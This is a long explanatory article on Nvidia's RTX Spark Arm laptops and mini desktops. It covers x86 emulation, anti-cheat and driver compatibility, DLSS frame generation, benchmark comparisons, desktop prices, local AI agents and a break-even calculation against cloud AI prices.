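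Games often lose less than that, because emulation slows the main processor but not the graphics processor. Suppose the main processor needs 8 milliseconds to prepare each frame (one complete image) and the graphics processor needs 16 to draw it. The two work in parallel, so the slower one determines the frame rate, which is about 62 frames per second. If emulation makes the main processor 10% slower, it needs 8.9 milliseconds per frame and the frame rate doesn't change.

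A competitive shooter at low settings might need only 5 milliseconds of drawing per frame. The main processor then limits the frame rate, and the same slowdown cuts it from 125 to about 112 frames per second.

PC Gamer's *This is me playing Alan Wake 2's native Arm build* fits the first case. The writer tried three games with demanding graphics on a pre-release Surface Laptop Ultra and noticed little difference between the native version of Alan Wake 2 and the emulated versions of Pragmata and Indiana Jones. The writer wasn't free to explore the settings, so this was only an impression.

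Nvidia doesn't expect every studio to make a native version. Jo Vivoli, a senior manager in its technical marketing team, promised help with both native and emulated games, according to PC Gamer's *I expected Nvidia's keynote to leave out gaming entirely*. A Microsoft representative told the magazine that the company was checking the 200 most used creative programs and games and expected them to work by launch.

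### What emulation can't handle

Drivers are the biggest gap in compatibility. A driver lets Windows operate a device, and many drivers run in the kernel, the core of Windows. Prism translates ordinary programs but not kernel code, so these drivers need Arm versions. Windows comes with drivers for most mice, keyboards and recent printers. Old scanners, specialised audio interfaces and some VPN, antivirus and backup programs may not work until their makers release Arm drivers.

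A game's publisher or the online shop can also block it on Arm PCs. When DiFuria (2024), a product manager at Microsoft, encouraged studios to test their games on Arm, a reader with a new Surface Laptop replied with a list of games that wouldn't install. The list included three of Microsoft's own games, Forza Horizon 5, Halo Infinite and Starfield. Forza Horizon 5 produced a message that it was incompatible with the PC's processor.

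Copy protection can also cause trouble, because it may treat an unfamiliar processor or altered code as a sign of tampering. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says RTX Spark chip will support all major anti-cheat and DRM* reported in June that Nvidia and Microsoft were working with developers on native versions of this software, including the widely used Denuvo.

Someone moving from an older PC should therefore check the devices and specialised programs first. Browsers and Microsoft Office already have native Arm versions.

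### How fast is the main processor?

Chiappetta found low single-thread scores but solid multi-thread performance. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs on one core. Programs that compile code or render 3D images can split the work into many threads and use all 20 cores. Other programs do most of their work in one thread, so they depend on the speed of a single core.

In Geekbench 7 results from Tom's Guide, RTX Spark relies more on its number of cores than Apple's M5 Pro or Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme. Its multi-core score is 9.1 times its single-core score, compared with 8.0 times for the M5 Pro and 7.4 times for the Snapdragon.

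The launch laptop scored only 1% to 2% higher than an engineering sample from August. Notebookcheck recorded the sample's scores, 2,570 points on one core and 23,126 on all cores, before the listing disappeared from Geekbench's database.

The chip did less well in a leaked result from Cinebench 2026, which renders a 3D scene on the main processor. According to Notebookcheck, it was about level with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's M5 Max were noticeably faster on one core and on all cores. This test also used an engineering sample, so it is weaker evidence than the launch results.

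All these scores appear to be for native code. If emulation reduces performance by 10%, RTX Spark's single-core score would drop from 2,604 to about 2,340. An old x86 program that does most of its work in one thread therefore runs on slow cores and also has to be translated, whereas an Intel or AMD laptop would run it directly. The difference matters little in a word processor but could be annoying in a large spreadsheet or an engineering program.

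### Which online games work?

Many online games install anti-cheat software, which looks for programs that read or change the game's memory, for example to reveal hidden opponents. The strictest kind runs in the kernel, because a cheat with deeper access to the PC could otherwise hide from it. This makes it a driver, which Prism can't translate. The game itself might run well under emulation, but the player can't join the servers without working anti-cheat software.

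Kernel-level anti-cheat also keeps games such as Fortnite, Battlefield and Valorant off Linux, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's working with all the anti-cheat vendors to make competive games work*. On Arm, the solution is for each anti-cheat company to write a native driver, and Nvidia has used its influence in PC gaming to persuade them.

The first results came in June, when 91mobiles' *NVIDIA's RTX Spark made me believe in ARM gaming* described several matches of Fortnite on a demonstration machine. Valorant's anti-cheat software, Riot Vanguard, did not yet support Windows on Arm.

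Later announcements covered more games. TweakTown's *RTX Spark laptops will launch with support for EA's Javelin Anticheat* reported that Battlefield 6 and EA Sports FC 26 would work on the first laptops. Nvidia added Apex Legends in August. Just before the launch, Jornal 24 Horas published a longer list from Nvidia in *RTX Spark será compatível com vários games no lançamento; confira lista* (2026). Microsoft had named several others in June, as quoted in Campbell's *Nvidia RTX Spark gains "native anti-cheat" support for Windows in many games*.

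| Game | Status on RTX Spark |
|---|---|
| Fortnite | Ran in June; on Nvidia's October list |
| Counter-Strike 2, Dota 2, Rocket League, The Finals, Arc Raiders | On Nvidia's October list |
| PUBG: Battlegrounds, Naraka: Bladepoint, War Thunder | On Microsoft's June list |
| Battlefield 6, EA Sports FC 26 | Promised for launch |
| Apex Legends | Support announced in August |
| Valorant | Did not work in June; launch status unconfirmed |
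| Call of Duty | Expected in 2027 |

Most of these entries are company promises, not test results, and the Valorant entry calls for particular caution. Jornal 24 Horas reported that Nvidia was working to make Vanguard, Valorant's anti-cheat software, run. But the same sentence also lists Ricochet, the anti-cheat software for Call of Duty, which missed the launch, so being listed there doesn't guarantee that a game works. Valorant players would be safer waiting for confirmation from Riot before buying.

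The day before launch, Chiappetta still listed "some anti-cheat incompatibility" as a drawback of the platform. PurePC's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X* (2026) reported on October 19 that more than ten popular anti-cheat systems had worked from the start and that the companies were adding others.

Several more single-player games are now confirmed to run on the laptops, but players are still waiting for Call of Duty. On October 21, IO Interactive confirmed that its James Bond game, 007 First Light, had been playable on them since launch day (Kicevski, 2026, *007 First Light Is Now Playable on NVIDIA RTX Spark Laptops*). A week later, Rastogi announced support for Portal with RTX and the Half-Life 2 RTX demo.

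Owners of other Arm laptops may benefit from this work too. Hardawar (2026) argues in *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is good for Windows* that the chip could help Windows PCs in general. A native game or anti-cheat driver written because of RTX Spark could also run on a Qualcomm laptop if its developer supports that hardware.

### What 100 frames per second means

In June, Nvidia promised 100 frames per second at 1440p (2,560 by 1,440 pixels) in the latest games, PC Gamer's *Not just for AI agents* reported. The claim assumes DLSS, which can raise the frame rate in two different ways.

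The first is upscaling. The graphics processor draws the game at a lower resolution, and a neural network enlarges the image, using earlier frames to restore detail. On a 1440p screen, DLSS's Quality mode draws the game at 1,707 by 960, or 44% of the screen's pixels. Performance mode draws it at 1,280 by 720, or 25%. The picture can lose some fine detail, but the game runs faster and responds sooner to the player.

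The second is frame generation, in which a neural network creates extra frames between the ones the game draws. Movement looks smoother, but the extra frames don't react to the mouse or controller. The technique also adds a small delay, because the game has to hold back a finished frame while the chip creates the ones that go before it.

Phantom Blade Zero, an action game that came out on October 28, supports up to sixfold frame generation, according to Rastogi. The same 100 frames per second can therefore feel very different to play:

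| Frame generation | Frames the game draws per second | Time between drawn frames |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 100 | 10 milliseconds |
| 2x | 50 | 20 milliseconds |
| 4x | 25 | 40 milliseconds |
| 6x | about 17 | 60 milliseconds |

With fourfold frame generation and upscaling in Performance mode, the game draws only one sixteenth of the pixels that reach the screen. That may be acceptable in a slow adventure game, but a competitive shooter would feel sluggish. NVIDIA also lists Reflex 2 for RTX Spark. Reflex 2 reduces input delay and can shift a finished image to match the latest mouse movement, but it can't make a game that draws 25 frames per second react like one that draws 100.

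### How fast do games run?

Nvidia's public demonstrations did little to test the claim. MySmartPrice's *Hands-On with Gaming on NVIDIA's RTX Spark Laptops at Computex 2026* (2026) describes games running smoothly at high resolutions in June, but there was no frame-rate counter and Nvidia wouldn't confirm a figure. In August, Tom's Guide's *I tested 6 RTX Spark laptops for gaming*, also without a counter, judged by eye that every game ran well above 60 frames per second at medium to high settings with DLSS on.

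Gizmodo's *Nvidia's RTX Spark Laptops Are the Kick in the Ass* reports that the emulated version of Pragmata ran at around 60 frames per second without stuttering on a preproduction Surface Laptop Ultra, with DLSS 4.5 upscaling. If the game rendered all of those frames, twofold frame generation could raise the frame rate to somewhat over 100. Nvidia's claim is therefore plausible for some demanding games, but only with generated frames.

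Frame rates on the DGX Spark depend heavily on how games are tested. Tom's Hardware's *As expected, Nvidia's $3,999 mini AI supercomputer tested in gaming* (2025) reports that a user got about 50 frames per second in Cyberpunk 2077 at 1080p with medium settings. Nvidia objected that the machine could exceed 175 at the same resolution with high settings and heavy ray tracing, but it used different emulation software, along with DLSS 4 and multi-frame generation.

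| Machine | Game and settings | DLSS | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, user's test | Cyberpunk 2077, 1080p, medium | Apparently off | About 50 |
| DGX Spark, Nvidia's test | Cyberpunk 2077, 1080p, high, ultra ray tracing | Upscaling and generated frames | Over 175 |
| Preproduction Surface Laptop Ultra | Pragmata, emulated, resolution not given | Upscaling | Around 60 |
| RTX Spark laptops, Nvidia's claim | Latest games, 1440p | On | 100 |

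Multi-frame generation in DLSS 4 triples or quadruples the frame rate, so the game itself probably draws only 44 to 58 of Nvidia's 175 frames per second. That is about the same as the user's result, though with more demanding settings. Neither number predicts a laptop's speed well. The DGX Spark has nearly the same graphics processor, but it runs Linux and has to translate both the x86 instructions and the game's requests to Windows.

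Nvidia puts RTX Spark in the same class as the laptop RTX 5070, while Notebookcheck expected it to perform between that chip and the faster RTX 5070 Ti. RTX Spark has slightly more graphics cores than the 5070 Ti, but they run at a lower clock speed because its power limit is lower.

The lower estimate seems safer for long gaming sessions. The leaked Surface in Notebookcheck's Cinebench report had a sustained limit of 80 watts, or 95 watts for short bursts, shared by the main and graphics processors. A laptop RTX 5070 alone can use up to 100 watts in a thick gaming machine. It also has more memory bandwidth, which it doesn't share with the main processor.

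### Why reviewers disagree about gaming

Tom's Hardware concluded that gaming isn't RTX Spark's "strong suit". TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* recommends the chip as "a great all-around package" for people who want to play games, do creative work and write code with AI on the move.

The two verdicts seem to rest on different comparisons, which makes them easier to reconcile. TechRadar's reviewer likens the chip to Apple's M series and treats its gaming speed as a bonus, and by that standard RTX Spark does well. Notebookcheck expected it to beat Apple's chips in games because of better drivers, and to be far ahead of AMD's Strix Halo and the Snapdragon X2 Elite in graphics. TechRadar had also started with modest expectations, which gaming exceeded in its August article, *I was left craving an RTX Spark-powered laptop after my hands-on* (2026).

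The case for RTX Spark is much weaker against a gaming laptop. A machine with an Intel or AMD processor and a laptop RTX 5070 has similar graphics speed, needs no emulation and runs the online games that RTX Spark still can't. The 128GB of memory in the most expensive RTX Spark models adds almost nothing for gaming, since today's games rarely need more than a fraction of it. A gaming laptop is the better choice for someone who mainly plays games. RTX Spark suits someone who wants a thin laptop for AI or 3D work and plays mostly single-player games.

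### AI characters in games

Game characters normally choose from lines and actions that developers wrote in advance. Nvidia's ACE technology lets developers connect a character to a language model, which can run on the player's own graphics processor. The best-known examples date from 2025 and come from the South Korean publisher KRAFTON, which also supports RTX Spark.

In KRAFTON's life simulation inZOI, a model with half a billion parameters helps characters plan their day and react to events. KRAFTON and Nvidia also showed PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for PUBG that can talk with the player, look for equipment and fight. Nvidia described an eight-billion-parameter model for it. Its advantage over an ordinary computer-controlled teammate is that the player can ask for things like a particular kind of ammunition in normal speech instead of choosing from a menu.

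PUBG is on Microsoft's list of compatible games, but its AI teammate may still not work on RTX Spark. The highlights of Nvidia's October 28 update don't include AI characters. The new AI features for games that Rastogi describes in the update mostly improve graphics, such as more realistic lighting and materials in Portal with RTX.

RTX Spark has enough memory for such characters. At 4.5 bits per weight, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up 4.5GB, which could be a problem on a graphics card with 8GB. Memory bandwidth is more likely to be a problem on RTX Spark. To write 20 tokens per second, the chip has to read all the weights 20 times a second, which uses 90GB per second. That is almost a third of the full chip's bandwidth, so the game could slow down whenever the teammate speaks. The half-billion-parameter model needs less than 6GB per second at the same rate, so small models are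 much better suited to characters that have to respond during play.

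## What do the compact desktops add?

The compact desktops have the full RTX Spark chip and a higher power limit. This speeds up image generation by about a fifth but barely affects how fast a language model generates text. More usefully, a desktop can stay on all day and run agents for a household or small team while its owner's laptop is elsewhere. Microsoft's desktop costs slightly more than its 128GB laptop, even though the desktop has no screen or battery.

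### The machines and their prices

Manufacturers can give a desktop between 24GB and 128GB of memory, but Nvidia allows them to use only the 20-core chip, according to Timm. The ASUS and MSI machines come with 64GB or 128GB.

The ASUS ProArt GR1X is a box 15cm square and 5cm high that weighs 1.48kg. ASUS's announcement on TechPowerUp, *ASUS Announces Availability of the ProArt GR1X*, lists HDMI, four USB-C ports, ten-gigabit Ethernet and slots for two drives. It lists no rectangular USB-A ports, so some keyboards and memory sticks would need an adapter. According to Notebookcheck's *ProArt GR1X* (2026), the computer draws power through one of the USB-C ports, which leaves three for other devices. *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me with its local AI* (Bithrey, 2026) calls the port selection "odd".

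Walker presents the fast Ethernet port as a way to move large files to and from network storage. The port's ten gigabits per second equals 1.25GB per second, so copying the 66GB gpt-oss-120b model takes just under a minute if the drives can keep up. Ordinary gigabit Ethernet would take almost nine minutes.

MSI's EdgeMesa N AI+ is about the same size, at 1.3 litres. In Germany, it costs €4,599 with 64GB of memory and 1TB of storage, or €7,999 with 128GB and 4TB. Buyers who need only the extra storage can save money by replacing the drive themselves. Timm found the drive behind four screws, one of them under a seal. The slot takes only short drives, which currently hold up to 4TB.

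Dell's Creator Edition Desktop cost $7,590 with 128GB of memory and 2TB of storage on November 28, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). With a 1TB drive, it cost about $400 less.

Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box missed the November 18 launch but was in stock ten days later. It's for software developers, and Microsoft planned to sell it only in the US, through its own website. HP's desktop is called the OmniDesk, according to Notebookcheck's *Asus reveals pro-grade Mac Studio rival mini PC* (2026). Walker described the OmniDesk and the machines from Acer and Gigabyte as "coming soon".

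| Desktop | Memory and storage | Price | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 64 or 128GB; 1 or 2TB with 64GB | under $6,000 as tested | November 18 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | 64GB, 1TB | €4,599 | November 18 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | 128GB, 4TB | €7,999 | November 18 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | 128GB, 2TB | $7,590 | November 18 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128GB, 2TB | $5,999.99 | in stock by November 28 |
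| HP OmniDesk; Acer and Gigabyte models | up to 128GB | not announced at launch | "coming soon" on November 18 |

The Dev Box costs about $100 more than a Surface Laptop Ultra with the same memory and half the storage. MSI's most expensive RTX Spark laptop and desktop both cost €7,999 in Germany. Desktops usually cost less than equivalent laptops, but here the chip and memory probably make up so much of the price that leaving out the screen saves little.

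### What the extra power does

The desktops can draw up to 140 watts, compared with 80 for the laptops, which may speed up some jobs by more than the 15% maximum Nvidia gives. In *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, Hunt and Bowden (2026) tested the effect of extra wattage and cooling and report that AI image generation was nearly 22% faster on the GR1X, presumably compared with an RTX Spark laptop. If that laptop ran below 80 watts or slowed down as it got hot, the gap would be wider than Nvidia's figure.

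With this gain, a picture that takes 45 seconds on a laptop would take about 37 on a desktop. Bithrey also found that the GR1X has faster graphics than any laptop version.

The desktops' main processor seems almost no faster than the laptops' in short tests. *The Era of the AI Super-Desktop Has Arrived* (Ackerman, 2026) reports Geekbench 7 scores of 2,620 on one core and 23,193 on all cores for the MSI. The laptop chip in Tom's Guide's test scored 2,604 and 23,610. A desktop could still finish a long programming job sooner, because a thin laptop may have to slow down to stay cool.

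Ackerman, who also writes for Micro Center, which sells these machines, tested Cyberpunk 2077 on the MSI too. With medium ray tracing and DLSS upscaling, it ran at 66 frames per second at a resolution slightly above 1080p. Fourfold frame generation raised that to 220, but the game itself produced only 55 of those frames, 16% fewer than without frame generation, because creating the extra frames also takes computing power.

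Token generation should improve least, because the desktop's memory is no faster than the laptop's. Someone who mostly chats with a single local model would hardly notice the difference.

### A computer that stays on

An agent on a laptop normally stops when the owner closes the lid and the computer goes to sleep. Hermes can carry out scheduled tasks and instructions sent from a phone only while its PC is awake. Walker argues for a desktop because it can keep agents and scheduled tasks going "while a laptop travels or handles other work".

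For example, a photographer could leave a desktop to process the day's pictures overnight and have Hermes write a summary by seven in the morning. While travelling, the photographer could message Hermes to ask it to find a contract on the desktop.

The desktop can also run models for other computers in the house through PAIR. A family could buy one 128GB desktop and use gpt-oss-120b from several cheap laptops, even though the model is too large for their own memory. This costs much less than buying 128GB of memory for each person.

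A laptop left plugged in at home with sleep turned off can run agents overnight like a desktop, but its owner then can't take it along. An agent that relies on a cloud model needs so little local computing power that almost any old PC can run it. An RTX Spark desktop therefore makes sense mainly for someone who also wants to run the model locally.

An unattended agent that misunderstands a task at midnight can repeat the mistake until morning, so limits on what it can change matter more than they do when someone is watching. Windows also restarts from time to time to install updates, and scheduled jobs may not run afterward unless the owner has set the agent and the program that runs the model to start again automatically.

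Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC benchmarks* describes a week with one of the desktops. The reviewer, Jason England, called it "brilliant" and "Power user heaven, wallet hell", but considered the "AI tax" optional for nearly everyone. That seems fair, since few households have enough work for an agent to keep such a computer busy all night.

### One request or eight

A computer that serves a family or several agents has to handle requests at the same time, and this changes which machine is fastest. StorageReview tested four desktops with Qwen3.8 27B at about 4.85 bits per weight. Voltgrid News compares the results, which count only the tokens the model wrote:

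| Desktop | One request (tokens per second) | Eight requests, total | Eight requests, each | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | 19.8 | 35.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 times |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 13.1 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 times |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | 13.0 | 39.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 times |
| Dell Pro Precision (GB10, 64GB) | 11.0 | 35.3 | 4.4 | 3.2 times |

The Corsair's Intel graphics card performs better with one request because it has faster memory. Memory speed matters less with eight requests, because batching uses each reading of the weights for all of them.

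In each round, every request gets one new token. The Corsair takes 51 milliseconds per round with one request and 226 with eight, so each extra request adds about 25 milliseconds. The ASUS takes 76 milliseconds with one request and 200 with eight, so each extra request adds about 18. If the time grows steadily between those points, the ASUS becomes faster than the Corsair at about five requests.

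Writing 40 tokens per second with this model takes about 2.2 trillion calculations per second, less than half a percent of the chip's theoretical peak, so peak calculation speed can't explain the extra time. Some of that time goes on reading each request's own cache. Much of the rest is probably due to software, since llama.cpp has to unpack the compressed weights before it can multiply them. The Corsair also used a different version of llama.cpp's graphics code, written for Intel hardware. StorageReview's *Intel Arc Pro B70 Review* called the card Intel's most promising for desktop AI but "at times" also "the most frustrating".

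Processing the prompts may also explain some of the slowdown. On the Dell, each prompt had 8,192 tokens and each reply 1,024, so eight requests required processing about 65,500 tokens and generating 8,200. Processing the prompts would take about 79 seconds at the calculation speed the DGX Spark reached with Gemma 3 12B in the same four-bit format. Generating 8,200 tokens at 35.3 per second takes 232 seconds. If StorageReview's totals include prompt processing, it would account for about a third of the run, and a chip that calculates faster would have a real advantage.

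The Corsair's lead with one request is well supported. In the same review, StorageReview tested a 128GB Dell with the GB10 on prompts as long as the Corsair's, and the Dell generated 11.2 tokens per second. RTX Spark's lead with eight requests is less certain, because the ASUS and MSI may have had shorter prompts, and the Dell, which has nearly the same chip as RTX Spark, only tied with the Corsair. The safest conclusion is that the Corsair loses its lead with eight requests and that RTX Spark may be slightly faster.

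Five tokens per second each is slow for eight people waiting for answers, but overnight only the total matters. In eight hours, the ASUS could generate about 1.15 million tokens with eight requests at once, but only 377,000 with one. An owner with a long list of independent jobs would get more done overnight by letting the agent run several at once.

These results are for a model that fits on every machine. The Intel card has 32GB of its own memory, so gpt-oss-120b would need several cards, but one 128GB RTX Spark desktop can hold it.

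### AMD, power and noise

The closest rivals are small desktops with AMD's Strix Halo chips. Their memory is slightly slower, so RTX Spark should generate tokens a little faster. The difference is larger in prompt processing. Tom's Hardware's review of the DGX Spark found it much faster than Strix Halo at processing prompts, so the first word of an answer usually appeared sooner. An RTX Spark desktop should have a similar advantage, which will matter most to someone whose agents read long documents.

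AMD has the advantage in memory capacity. GMKtec's EVO-X5 Pro has 192GB, which on paper is enough to hold the 142GB four-bit version of DeepSeek v4 Flash. However, Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) reports that it only tied in llama.cpp with a fast Ryzen AI Max+ 395 machine, which has less memory.

The same article gives figures for power and noise. ServeTheHome measured a peak of 198 watts for the whole GMKtec computer and 41 to 42 decibels under load, which is easy to hear in a quiet room. The RTX Spark desktops should have a similar peak power draw. The GR1X takes up to 180 watts through its USB-C port, of which the chip can use 140, leaving 40 for the drives, fans and anything plugged in. Running at that limit for 24 hours would use 4.3 kilowatt-hours, but a computer running an agent that mostly waits for work would use much less.

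Noise depends on each manufacturer's cooling. ASUS uses two fans and four heat pipes, with up to seven fan settings. MSI uses two fans, heat pipes and a vapour chamber, a flat, sealed container that spreads heat. Microsoft uses the Dev Box's aluminium case to draw heat away. In a bedroom or living room, the noise would be most noticeable during overnight jobs, when the owner may want to limit the fans and let the job run more slowly.

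Strix Halo and the DGX Spark seem about equally energy-efficient when generating text. In a Tom's Hardware test, both used about the same energy per token to generate 4,096 tokens with gpt-oss-120b from an empty context. This makes sense because both spend most of that time reading from similar memory.

### How they differ from the DGX Spark

ASUS's RTX Spark desktop, the GR1X, weighs the same as its DGX Spark model, the Ascent GX10. StorageReview's *ASUS Ascent GX10 Review* lists dimensions for the GX10 that match the GR1X's exactly. The GX10 comes with a larger, 240-watt power adapter, probably in part because its fast network card uses extra power.

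The main difference between the RTX Spark desktops and the DGX Spark is the operating system. The RTX Spark desktops run Windows, so they can also run Photoshop, Microsoft Office and most PC games. The DGX Spark runs Nvidia's version of Linux, which many AI developers prefer. Tom's Hardware described the DGX Spark as an "AI development toolbox" that isn't meant to replace an existing PC or Mac. Ackerman, a long-time reviewer of consumer technology, was more comfortable with Windows.

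| | RTX Spark desktop | DGX Spark and related machines |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Windows 11 | Linux |
| Memory for models, 64GB version | about 48GB | about 59GB |
| Memory for models, 128GB version | about 96GB | up to 121GB |
| Linking two machines to run one model | not advertised | yes |
| Price from Dell, 128GB and 2TB | $7,590 | $7,901 |

The memory that Windows reserves can determine whether a model fits. StorageReview found that Dell's 64GB and 128GB GB10 machines performed equally well until a job needed more than 58.8GB. A four-bit Llama 3.3 with a 25,000-word document needs about 50GB, so it should fit on the smaller Dell but not on a 64GB RTX Spark desktop.

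The DGX Spark is also easier to expand. TechPowerUp reports that, according to ASUS, two of its machines can work together on Llama 3.1 405B, a model far too large for one alone. Nvidia promotes the slower Ethernet port on the RTX Spark desktops for moving files.

The two lines overlap in purpose. ASUS recommends its DGX Spark machine for testing, running and fine-tuning models (training them a little further on the user's own examples), and presents the GR1X as a machine for running agents. But Walker also recommends the RTX Spark desktops for fine-tuning, using Unsloth's software.

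Microsoft's Dev Box comes closest to combining the two. According to Microsoft's *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026), it comes with Python, the code editor VS Code and a Linux environment that can already use the graphics processor through CUDA, so a developer can run Linux AI tools without giving up Windows. Someone who never needs Windows programs would do better with a DGX Spark, since it leaves more memory for models and Dell charges only $311 more for it.

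## Is running AI on one of these machines worth the price?

An RTX Spark machine is unlikely to pay for itself by replacing paid cloud AI. A $6,000 desktop that generated text for eight hours a day would take about 31 years to earn back its price, even assuming a fairly high cloud price for the same model. Processing long documents or handling several requests at once would shorten that to six to eight years. Better reasons to buy one are to keep data confidential, work offline or run software that needs CUDA. AMD machines with as much memory cost much less, and Apple's generate text faster.

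### How close to the frontier?

No RTX Spark machine can run the most capable AI models. The leading closed models run only on servers their owners control, and the best open-weight models are far too large. Nvidia uses the word "frontier" in its pitch for local AI, though the word normally refers to the most capable models.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared them on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores older and newer models on the same scale. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of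 Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical gap at about four months.

On some tests the gap almost disappears. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives coding agents realistic tasks to complete by typing commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, according to Kimi, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot already stores the weights in four bits:

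2,800 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400GB

The model takes up almost 15 times the 96GB that a 128GB RTX Spark machine can give its graphics processor. A desktop with 748GB of memory could hold about half of the model, and TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop* put the price of one at almost $91,100. Speed is also an obstacle. The active parameters take up 52GB, so a chip that reads 300GB per second could generate fewer than six tokens per second.

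| Open-weight model | Parameters | Size at four bits per weight | Fits in 128GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400GB | No |
| Amazon Ergo | about 1 trillion | about 500GB | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 275GB | No |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 284 billion | 142GB | No |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 61GB | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59GB | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 14GB | Yes |

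DeepSeek v4 Flash comes closest to fitting. At the 2.6 bits per parameter that Nvidia used for Bolt, it would take up about 92GB, leaving less than 4GB for everything else the graphics processor has to store. Compressing it that much would also make it less accurate.

The models that fit are clearly weaker. Qwen3.5-122B's score of 42 appears to come from an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On version 4.1 in June, Claude Fable 5 scored 56 and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 51, according to Wallstreetcn's *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4* (2026). Scores from different versions aren't exactly comparable, but the 14-point gap between Qwen3.5-122B and Claude Fable 5 is large for this index.

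Nvidia's own models show a similar difference. Nemotron 3 Super, which fits on a 128GB laptop, scored 36 on the earlier version, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is too large to fit, scored 48 on version 4.1.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in August. The Qwen model collected more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise in popularity the site has recorded, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The likes show that people want a model of this size, but they don't measure how well it does difficult work.

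The same report gives a better idea of what the largest open models can do. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which every model uses the same agent program, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks. A laptop owner can't assume that a model a hundredth of Kimi K3's size would do nearly as well.

Small models keep improving, and an owner can download each new one for free. A laptop bought in October will therefore run better models next year, though never the largest ones available at the time.

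### A break-even calculation

To test the argument that local AI saves money, suppose someone buys a desktop for $6,000 and runs Qwen3.8 27B on it instead of paying a cloud provider for the same model. The calculation uses these figures:

- The desktop writes 13.1 tokens per second with one request and 40.0 in total with eight, as Voltgrid News reports for the ASUS ProArt GR1X.
- The whole computer draws 150 watts while it works, and electricity costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour.
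- The cloud provider charges $0.30 per million tokens of input and $2 per million tokens of output.

The cloud prices are assumptions chosen to favour the desktop. Wallstreetcn reported that Nemotron 3 Ultra cost an average of $0.423 for input and $2.61 for output in June on OpenRouter, a marketplace for cloud models. Nemotron uses 55 billion parameters per token, about twice as many as Qwen, so Qwen should be cheaper to serve.

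At 13.1 tokens per second, the desktop generates about 47,000 tokens an hour. A cloud service would charge about nine cents for those tokens, and the desktop's electricity costs almost three cents, so the owner saves less than seven cents an hour.

years to break even = $6,000 ÷ (daily cloud bill − daily electricity) ÷ 365

| Daily use | Tokens written per day | Cloud bill avoided | Electricity | Years to break even |
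|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, one request | 94,000 | $0.19 | $0.05 | 122 |
| 8 hours, one request | 377,000 | $0.75 | $0.22 | 31 |
| 24 hours, one request | 1.13 million | $2.26 | $0.65 | 10 |
| 8 hours, eight requests | 1.15 million | $2.30 | $0.22 | 7.9 |
| 24 hours, eight requests | 3.46 million | $6.91 | $0.65 | 2.6 |
| 8 hours, one request, long prompts | 256,000 | $2.82 | $0.22 | 6.3 |

Every row except the last counts only the tokens the model writes. The hours are for continuous work. Someone who chats with a model on and off all day may keep it busy for only 20 minutes.

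Running eight requests at once lets the desktop generate three times as much text for the same electricity. But of the cases in the table, only running it this way 24 hours a day breaks even within the normal life of a computer, and few people have that much work for a model of this size.

Long prompts help because the chip reads much faster than it writes. In the last row, each job has 30,000 tokens of input, such as a long contract, and 1,000 tokens of output. The DGX Spark's results suggest that the desktop reads about 830 tokens per second in this format, so it would take 36 seconds to read the contract and another 76 to write the output. The cloud would charge $0.009 for the reading and $0.002 for the writing. The desktop can do about 256 such jobs in eight hours.

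That advantage shrinks if the jobs reuse the same text, because many providers charge less for input they have already processed. DeepSeek cuts its price for such input from $0.14 to $0.029 per million tokens.

A 128GB laptop gives much the same result, since it costs about as much and writes no faster.

### Which cloud model does it replace?

The result depends heavily on the cloud price. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million output tokens for v4 Flash, while the electricity to generate a million tokens on the desktop, one request at a time, costs about $0.57. For jobs that are mostly writing, DeepSeek would be cheaper even if the desktop had been free. The cloud model is also much larger and writes up to 84 tokens per second, so a 2,000-token answer can take 24 seconds instead of the desktop's two and a half minutes.

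The case is much stronger if Qwen can replace an expensive model. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, according to Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026). At those prices, 256 contracts a day would cost almost $18, and the desktop would pay for itself in 11 months. With 25 contracts a day, it would take more than nine years.

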